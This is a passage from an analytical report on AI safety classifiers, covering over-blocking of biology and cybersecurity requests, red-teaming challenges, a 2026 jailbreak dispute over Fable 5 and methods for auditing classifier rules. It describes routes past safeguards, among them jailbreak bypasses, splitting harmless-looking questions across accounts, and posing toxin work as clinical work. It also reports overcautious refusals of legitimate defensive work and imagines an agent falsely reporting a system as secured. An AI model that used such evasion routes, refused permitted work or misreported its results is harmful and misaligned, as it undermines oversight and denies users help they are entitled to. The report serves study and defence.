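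Complaints are also weak evidence of how often a classifier errs. *It blocked us at 'hello'* estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users, so even a tiny error rate would produce many angry posts. Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure is an average over every subject, and a biologist's sessions would have triggered them far more often.

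Some users may not have noticed when Fable 5's restrictions switched them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that the biology and cybersecurity restrictions redirected users openly, but Famulare described the switch in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as silent. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. People testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Anyone who didn't could have mistaken those answers for Fable 5's and would have missed some of the over-blocking.

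The company took the model down for part of June because of US export controls. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reported that it returned with a new classifier that might cause more false positives. Complaints about over-blocking in biology continued, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, called it a running joke and noted that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

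Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, generated new training data from the revised text, and retrained the classifier. The company introduced the new version in its own products on August 6 and planned to bring it to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later.

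In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable 5 can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. It still passes dual-use requests, such as those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that it planned to give researchers access through separate programs.

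The August update mostly corrected overblocking that Anthropic had chosen, and much of the material it unblocked was easy to recognize as harmless. The company's 2025 constitution for chemical weapons already listed high-school chemistry and common medications as permitted, so it could probably have exempted some basic biology from the start. Telling a drug designer from someone designing a toxin is much harder, and the update did not change that boundary.

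A drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests. Suppose the launch version flagged 10,000 biology requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new version flags 1,500. The reduction is 85 percent whether those 1,500 include all 50 harmful requests or only 30. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare both versions on the same expert-labeled set of harmful requests. The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it does not give a miss rate.

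The new carve-outs did not necessarily increase misses. Sharma and colleagues found that training on harmless examples near the boundary let them block attacks more aggressively, and the carve-outs supply such examples. But attackers can imitate the permitted requests, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. For example, someone could present a question about how a toxin affects the body as a clinical one. Most of the newly permitted requests probably carry little risk, given their subjects, but people outside the company can't check this without a published miss rate.

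By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, while still describing the safeguards as "intentionally broad". These descriptions are compatible because blocking a virologist's work is not a false positive if the company means to block virology. The low error rate also affects what users pay. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model produces any output, and says that charging for them helps disrupt coordinated attacks. A researcher whose blocked request falls back to a weaker model may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

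### When defenders sound like attackers

Cybersecurity also has a dual-use problem, because defenders study the techniques attackers use. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 conversations between AI models and students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event.

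The study measured refusals by models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), not by separate classifiers, so its figures don't describe the classifiers on Fable 5. They do show which features of a legitimate request can make an AI system treat it as an attack.

The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. The models most often refused to help with some of the most important defensive work, including 43.8 percent of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malware. They refused no requests for help analyzing logs, which rarely involve attack vocabulary.

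Requests containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for other requests, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contain different requests, so some of the gap may come from riskier tasks in the first group, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning.

In a further test, the researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 82.7 percent of the time. A program that used only attack terms and claims of authorization did so 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that the models reacted not only to individual words but also to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which would be harder to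 fix than a list of forbidden words.

The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned their authorization, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. They refused half of the requests that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorization. When the researchers removed the claims of authorization but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model sometimes refuses a request and then answers it on a second attempt.

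Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers also pretend to be security researchers. That suspicion would be rational if attackers claim authorization more often than defenders do. The competition included no malicious users, so the study cannot show how often attackers make such claims or how many attacks the refusals would have prevented.

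The reported refusal rates are also probably too high. The researchers counted refusals automatically by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be used for", which can count a helpful answer with a safety warning as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35 percent to be refusals, compared with 50 percent by the automatic method. The comparisons between groups may still hold, unless warnings are more common in answers to requests about attacks, which seems likely enough to matter.

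The researchers argue that over-blocking helps attackers, because attackers can switch to models without safeguards while defenders are often tied to approved ones. This is persuasive for tasks that freely available models do well, but less so for tasks that only the strongest models can do, because an attacker who loses access to those models has no equally good substitute. The argument therefore supports narrow rules more strongly for routine defense than for finding the most complex flaws.

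The problem could worsen as companies give defensive work to AI agents. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has secured the system. Operators also tend to tell such agents explicitly that they have permission to investigate attacks, and statements of this kind increased refusals in the study. A developer could check whether its separate classifiers have the same weakness by sending them matched requests with and without a claim of authorization.

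Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) point out in *Blind Refusal* that a model can go wrong by upholding a rule that doesn't deserve it, whereas most tests of over-blocking count a refusal as wrong only when the request is harmless. They had an AI model generate cases in which users wanted to evade rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception, such as a journalist facing censorship under an authoritarian government. The 18 model versions they tested refused 75.4 percent of these requests overall, often even though they recognized the problem with the rule.

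These too are refusals by models, and judging whether a housing policy is just isn't a weapons classifier's job. But tests of classifiers have a similar gap. A test labeled according to the written policy checks whether the classifier follows the policy and assumes the policy is right. If the policy says to block toxicology, every block on a toxicologist counts as a success, whether or not it serves the threat model.

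Pattison and colleagues also cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues, who found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. This pattern among existing models doesn't prove that every improvement in safety requires more over-blocking. Refusing more of everything raises both rates, but a model that understands the subject better could reduce both kinds of error.

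### Dangerous requests that the rules leave out

Users complain when a rule blocks too much, but developers usually get no signal when it blocks too little. An attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it, and the classifier doesn't flag the conversation for review, so developers have to look for these gaps deliberately.

Many gaps begin before anyone writes a rule. Anthropic's first classifiers for its CBRN tier covered only biological weapons, so a request for help with a chemical weapon fell within the harm named in the tier but outside the classifier's rules. Whether this counts as under-inclusion depends on how an auditor defines H. If the auditor uses the narrower threat model behind the classifier, there is no gap, because Anthropic had already left chemical weapons out of that model.

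Tests based on that narrow threat model will not find such gaps. Before releasing the classifiers, Anthropic checked their coverage with several sets of biology questions. The classifiers blocked the prompt or the response for 64.6 percent of questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, 72.3 percent of those from the Virology Capabilities Test, and 100 percent of those from Anthropic's own study of people planning an attack.

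Anthropic did not expect to block 100 percent of the questions in the public tests, because their creators had left out the most hazardous material. An unblocked question might reveal a gap in the rules, or it might be an ordinary question that the rules should allow. The perfect score on the internal questions is more reassuring about the kind of attack Anthropic was already worried about, but it provides little evidence about other kinds, because Anthropic had that attack in mind when it wrote both the rules and the test.

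Occasional enforcement errors matter much more when a threat requires little guidance. Anthropic still meant its classifiers to block such threats, so the written rule may fully cover the request. But if a classifier blocks 95 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who needs one answer and tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting it. Someone who needs 30 different answers, with 14 attempts at each, has around a one in 500 million chance of getting them all.

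Real attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again. A person who makes 14 attempts also gives the company several chances to notice the account. Still, the difference shows why so much of Anthropic's case for its safeguards depends on the assumption of prolonged help.

#### Harmless-looking questions that add up

An attacker might also collect useful information without asking a question that the rules cover. Anthropic replied in 2025 that this was unlikely to provide significant uplift, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

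That design goal is hard to meet. If a question is ordinary, many students and scientists will ask it too, so a rule that blocks the attacker will also block the students and scientists. If the rules allow the question, the attacker gets the answer. At the 0.5 percent error rate in the invented example, someone who asked 40 permitted questions would have about an 18 percent chance of being blocked at least once, and could look up any blocked answer elsewhere.

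A better defense of Anthropic's position is its uplift model, in which novices need detailed, correct advice to get past bottlenecks. Questions specific enough to elicit that advice may no longer look ordinary, so an attacker would eventually have to ask one that the classifier could recognize and block, even if it had allowed all the background questions.

This is plausible for novices but much less so for experts. A trained scientist can work out the steps between separate answers and ask narrow technical questions that sound like ordinary research because they usually are. Anthropic's earlier classifier mostly let the toxin projects through. Its rules were aimed at novices, but the result still shows how much sensitive work can look like legitimate science to a classifier.

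A classifier that reads a whole conversation can detect questions building toward something dangerous. If an attacker spreads those questions across several conversations or accounts, the classifier will miss the pattern unless another system reviews the history together. Offline monitoring might connect the conversations, but it would also mean examining many innocent researchers' work.

Researchers could test Anthropic's claim by giving people a safe project that resembles part of the threat model and letting them ask a model only permitted questions. If the participants did no better than a group with internet search, that would be good evidence that answers to harmless-looking questions provide little uplift. Anthropic's coverage figures don't measure this, because they come from questions that experts had already chosen for their sensitivity. Without such a test, the company's reply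 remains a hypothesis that is reasonable for novices but weak for experts.

#### Lists that grow old

Rules can also start to block too little even when their wording stays the same. Scientists develop new methods, attackers change their approach, and newer models can help with tasks that rule writers left out because earlier models couldn't help with them. A list of dangerous techniques won't include any invented after it was written. A rule that describes what a technique achieves might cover a new one, but only if the classifier can identify what the new technique is for.

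A rule may also keep blocking help that no longer gives an attacker any advantage, such as help finding Log4Shell today. Updating a list therefore means removing entries as well as adding them. Removing an entry is harder to justify inside a company than adding one, because a mistaken removal could contribute to a disaster, while an unnecessary entry only inconveniences users.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year. It planned to consult experts and monitor usage patterns to check whether its classifiers covered every area of concern. This monitoring may miss new threats if reviewers mostly see conversations that existing classifiers have flagged. To find threats the rules don't cover, reviewers would also need to examine a sample of the conversations the classifiers allowed.

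A yearly review can also fall behind the models. Anthropic published that report in May 2025, when its threat model centered on novices who needed weeks of help. By August 2026, it was citing sophisticated actors and state weapons programs to explain Fable 5's biology rules. A list of tasks chosen because novices struggle with them could omit advice valuable to an expert, even if every entry was still correct.

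## What adversarial testing of the boundary shows

Companies ask people to attack their classifiers to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. When a tester gets a dangerous answer, either the written rules didn't cover the request or the classifier failed to enforce them.

A test's design determines which faults it can reveal. If a company gives testers a fixed list of forbidden questions, every successful attack is an enforcement error, because the rules already cover everything on the list. Testers can find gaps in the rules only if they choose their own tasks, and someone then has to judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

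Anthropic tested for the two faults separately before it released its first biology classifiers in May 2025. Its coverage tests checked how many questions from several existing sets the classifiers would block. For its robustness tests, Anthropic took 25 biology questions it had already classed as harmful and disguised them with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of these. Anthropic also replayed attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early version of the system. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. But neither robustness test could reveal a dangerous kind of question that Anthropic had not thought to include.

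### The public challenge on an early classifier

Anthropic's largest published tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they involved early chemical weapons classifiers that the company never used in its products. In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the system answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

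Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight forbidden questions and showed participants how a grader scored their answers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50 hours.

The hours people spent give a better idea of how many attackers could beat the system than a record of whether anyone succeeded, since every such system can probably be beaten. They also show that a method that worked on one question did not carry over easily to the next, which matters because Anthropic's threat model assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader and might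 not notice that an answer was wrong.

However, the effort of finding a jailbreak protects the system only until someone shares a working method. Anthropic therefore pays people between $1,500 and $26,000 to report universal jailbreaks for CBRN weapons. A skilled tester who needs 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top reward. The company also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, partly to check whether jailbreaks sell for more than it offers.

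Anthropic also measured the quality of the answers, because a jailbreak that damages the model's answers gives an attacker less uplift. The grader counted how many important details each answer shared with answers from a model without safeguards. The successful jailbreaks scored lower than the unguarded model on seven of the eight questions, and averaged about 4.8 across all eight, compared with about 7.0 for the unguarded model. Part of the gap probably arose because the challenge gave people no reason to improve an answer once it reached the passing score, so they moved on. The small planning trial is better evidence that a jailbreak can reduce uplift, though it tested only one jailbreak. In that trial, people using a jailbroken model did about as well as people with only internet search.

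Anthropic warned that the classifiers it released in 2025 might be easier to beat than the ones in the challenge, because the released versions were smaller and were set to block fewer harmless requests. Some questions are also easier to get answered than others, so an attacker with different questions might need much less time.

### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards.

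Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower bypass within days. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' leading models were a concern too. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

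On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. That evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic needed approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides still give different accounts of that day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denies it, saying that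 the first call included no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington, but several days of talks ended without a deal. Meanwhile, dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

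#### What Anthropic found when it repeated the tasks

During those two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

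This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. Anthropic had earlier described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known, and a test on easy flaws can't show whether the same method would help find difficult ones. Testers would have to try it on flaws that other models cannot find, and Anthropic's published comparison covers only the tasks in the report.

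Officials thought the bypass reached much further. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The government has not published evidence for this. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the bypass achieved, although outsiders have not seen what the National Security Agency relied on.

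#### Whether crossing the safety margin is a failure

The classifier let through a behavior that Anthropic had meant it to block. But Anthropic said it had meant to block it only as part of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it gets into the margin but no further, because the margin is there to keep jailbreaks from reaching the dangerous requests.

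Treating every such bypass as a serious failure would penalize companies for taking precautions. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, but only one blocks simple vulnerability searches as a precaution. If a tester gets around that block, the cautious company has a jailbreak to explain, while the other has none because it answers the same request openly. A regulator that punished the first company would encourage both to stop blocking requests as a precaution.

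Amazon Web Services later described the safeguards in similar terms. In its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the safeguards' most important objective was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". A bypass that exposes only shallow flaws doesn't defeat that objective.

The government still had reasons to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as minor. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a successful attack on the outer part of the barrier suggests that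 the rest may also fail, even if the first answers to get through are harmless.

Officials also had little public information to help them tell the margin from the core. Anthropic published its four categories of cybersecurity work only in July, after the dispute had ended. Those categories place exploit development in high-risk dual use, which Anthropic means to block, so the exploit demonstration in Amazon's finding seems to fall outside the margin. It was probably an enforcement error under the written rules, although it added almost no uplift because weaker models could produce the same exploit.

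Some of Anthropic's defenders did not think there had been a bypass. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Moussouris describes the behavior as the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. If that is right, the rules were too broad, and a better classifier would only have blocked the behavior more reliably. The open letter went further, describing Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If true, that would weaken both the case for the export controls and Anthropic's reason for having such strong safeguards.

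### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes.

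| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same, or an expert has to sort good outputs from bad |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
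| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain, another name for uplift, takes priority over the other axes. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. A bypass therefore counts as a security problem only if it gives attackers something they could not already get. Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, or close to it, based on the evidence Anthropic has published.

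For anything above zero, testers add the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced one very dangerous result, if the company has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

Reviewers need the power to raise a level because adding scores can give a serious jailbreak a low total. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak exposes a critical flaw that no other tool could find, but it works only on that flaw, takes weeks of skilled effort and is a well-kept secret. It scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes, for a total of 4. Another gives only slight help, but it works with every kind of attack on the first attempt, and anyone can find it online. It scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13.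 Many security teams would want to deal with the first one sooner, and the draft allows reviewers to raise its level for that reason.

The floor prevents a company from arguing down an embarrassing result after the scoring, but the company can still give low scores in the first place. Outsiders can check part of the scoring by giving other public models the same task and seeing whether they do as well. It is harder to check how much further a jailbreak might go, because that means running the jailbreak against the strongest model on harder problems.

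The scale also reflects Anthropic's side of its disagreement with the government. A bypass that reaches only the safety margin will usually offer little capability gain, so it will get a low score or none. Officials who see any bypass as a warning could accept every score and still want a faster response than the score suggests. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak one level if it combines dangerously with others. But Anthropic does not say whether reviewers can also raise a finding already scored CJS-0.

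### How patches widen the rules in practice

Anthropic fixed the June bypass by training a new classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

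The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's list of benign uses, published in July, includes debugging as work that its classifiers are not intended to block. A programmer whose session suddenly switched to a weaker model could have read that list and found no explanation, because it still described debugging as allowed after the classifier's boundary had moved.

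Anthropic had seen a similar side effect in 2025. The retraining that cut the attack success rate from 11 percent to 0.53 percent also made the classifier block about 36 more of every 1,000 hard but harmless biology questions, although no drafter had decided that those questions were dangerous.

The 2025 result is better evidence of a general improvement than the June patch's figure of more than 99 percent, because Anthropic tested the retrained classifier on newer attacks than the ones behind its training data. The June figure shows only that the patch works against the technique it was built to stop. A different route to the same behavior might succeed more or less often.

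Patches of this kind are attractive because they are quick to make. In 2025, Anthropic needed only 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. Correcting the extra false positives takes further work, because the company has to generate harmless examples from the newly blocked area. This work is also less urgent, since a new jailbreak can bring a call from the government, while a programmer who loses an hour to a false positive can only complain. After several patches, a classifier could unintentionally end up blocking far more than its written rules require.

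Safeguards can lower a model's performance even on work unrelated to the threat. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5.1 lost the points on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity. The gap reflects all of those safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much any one patch contributed. Anthropic could find out simply by comparing the two versions after each change.

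A company can limit how many harmless requests a classifier patch blocks by testing every patch on new attempts to elicit the forbidden behavior and on harmless requests that resemble them. If the patched classifier blocks many more of the harmless requests than before, the company can retrain it or openly decide to widen the rules.

### Visible and hidden blocks

Attackers can learn from a refusal that an attempt failed and that they should try something else. A company can prevent this by hiding its blocks, but then its other users won't know about the blocks either. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5 and reversed the decision within days.

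The hidden safeguards covered requests for help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. For biology and cybersecurity requests, the system told users when it switched models. Anthropic was concerned that its recent models could speed up their own development. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's description of measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about building such models. The model still replied, but users had no way to know that it was giving less help than it could. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

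Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them it won't. Anthropic soon announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity. Developers who connect their own software to the model would also get a reason for each refusal. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was mainly about speed. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

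A company that expects people to probe its classifier may add a wide margin, which blocks many harmless requests. If attackers can't tell when they have been blocked, the company may be able to use a smaller margin and block fewer legitimate users. The public challenge showed how much feedback can matter, since even people who could see their scores needed dozens of rounds to get some answers.

A hidden block leaves the few people it wrongly affects worse off than a visible one would. They don't know that anything has happened, so they can't appeal, rephrase the question or move to another model. They may also trust a poor answer and build on it. A researcher comparing AI models could mistake the interference for a lack of ability and publish a false result.

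Hidden blocks also make it harder for the company to support its claim of very few false positives. Users report visible mistakes, as they did with Fable 5's biology rules, and the company can use those reports to find faults in the rules or the classifier. When blocks are hidden, the company has to find nearly all the mistakes itself by reviewing flagged conversations. Hidden blocks also make outside testers' results harder to interpret. If Fable 5 had hidden its cybersecurity blocks, Amazon's researchers could have received a weak answer without knowing whether the safeguards had worked or the model had done badly.

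## Auditing the path from threat model to classifier

Testers who get past a classifier learn that the system failed, but they often can't tell which step in building it caused the failure. An auditor with access to the threat model, the rules, the training data and a sample of decisions can check each step against the one before it.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does every critical step in the threat model have a rule? | Share of critical steps that at least one rule covers |
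| Does every rule serve a critical step? | Share of rules that trace back to a step, and share of blocked requests that fall under the rest |
| Do independent readers apply the text alike? | Agreement beyond chance, such as Cohen's kappa |
| Does the training data match the text? | For each rule, share of labels that readers working only from the text would also choose |
| Does the classifier match the text? | Recall and false-positive rate for each rule, with labels based on the text |
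| Do the decisions track harm? | Recall on requests that specialists judge useful to an attacker, and how much help attackers still get |

Most of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published are about their classifiers' decisions. The companies have published much less about whether their rules match their threat models.

### Matching critical steps with rules

In a hypothetical case, a threat model lists 20 critical steps and the policy contains 30 rules. The rules cover 18 of the steps, so coverage is 90 percent. Of the 30 rules, 24 trace back to a step, and the other six need an explanation. One might be a deliberate safety margin, and another might be a response to an old jailbreak, a rule nobody has reviewed since.

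Counting steps and rules doesn't show how much each one matters. The six unexplained rules might account for 2 percent of blocked requests or for 70 percent. The two uncovered steps might matter less than they seem to, because critical steps are by definition ones an attacker cannot skip, so someone who gets help with those two still has to complete the other 18. A gap is most dangerous at the step where attackers would otherwise be most likely to fail.

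The auditor also needs a way to check whether a rule covers a step, since a rule can mention the right topic and still permit the question that would help an attacker most. Specialists could write several requests that an attacker might send at each step, including some that don't reveal the goal. Readers who haven't seen the threat model would then judge each request using only the rules.

Language models can do part of this work. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used models to extract 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including financial regulations and the general specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models' behavior. Three models then classified each obligation by whether an AI assistant could obey or break it in a single response, and 489 received a yes from at least two of the three.

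A human expert checked a sample of 60 items and agreed with 94.4 percent of the obligations that the models had accepted from the companies' specifications, but only 50 percent of those from analytical reports. A threat model is probably more like an analytical report than a specification, because it mostly describes actors and events rather than what an assistant should do. Automated matching may therefore be least reliable at the start of the chain, although one expert and 60 items are weak evidence.

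The models restated the original passage faithfully in 94.6 percent of the cases the expert could check, but they tended to drop qualifiers. For example, if a model dropped the qualifier from Anthropic's ban on finding flaws that other models cannot easily find, the rule would become a ban on finding any flaw, and an auditor would count permitted answers as violations.

### Measuring agreement between readers

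If careful readers disagree about what a rule forbids, nobody can measure how well the classifier follows it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of requests on which two readers reach the same verdict, but it makes a rule that forbids very little look clearer than it is. Two readers who allow almost every request will usually agree, even if they choose the few they block at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

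> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two biologists apply the same policy to 100 requests.

| | Second biologist allows | Second biologist blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **First biologist allows** | 80 | 5 |
| **First biologist blocks** | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 requests. Each blocks 15 percent, so by chance they would both block 2.25 percent (0.15 × 0.15) and both allow 72.25 percent (0.85 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 74.5 percent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each had blocked half of the requests and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

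The lower value reflects a real problem, since the biologists agreed on only 10 of the 20 requests that at least one of them wanted to block. But kappa also depends on the mix of requests, so an auditor comparing two drafts of a rule has to use the same requests for both. A high kappa doesn't prove that the readers are right, because they may share a mistake.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to judge whether other models' answers complied with OpenAI's published specification. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.42, implying that chance would have produced about 48 percent agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the specification. The researchers had designed the scenarios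 to set one value against another, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

They also found an easy way to locate bad wording, by comparing answers from five OpenAI models and looking for the scenarios where the answers differed most. Compared with 0.7 percent of scenarios where the answers were similar, the judges faulted all five models in 9.7 percent of these high-disagreement scenarios. Many of these cases involved principles that conflicted or were ambiguous. A developer could do the same by training several classifiers from one constitution and having experts examine the requests on which the classifiers disagree.

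AI judges add another source of error because some are stricter than others. In *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and each slightly favored its own answers under its own company's rules. Rhodes and Singer found that changing the judge could move a model's compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. AI judges are therefore more useful for comparing two classifiers than for certifying that one meets a fixed target.

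### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried to apply some of the courts' long experience with ambiguous text to AI rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, then had five openly available models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85 percent.

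Those rules are broad moral principles, much vaguer than most of a weapons classifier's policy, so the figures are a poor guide to how often readers would disagree about such a policy. But phrases such as OpenAI's "meaningfully uplifting" are similarly open to interpretation.

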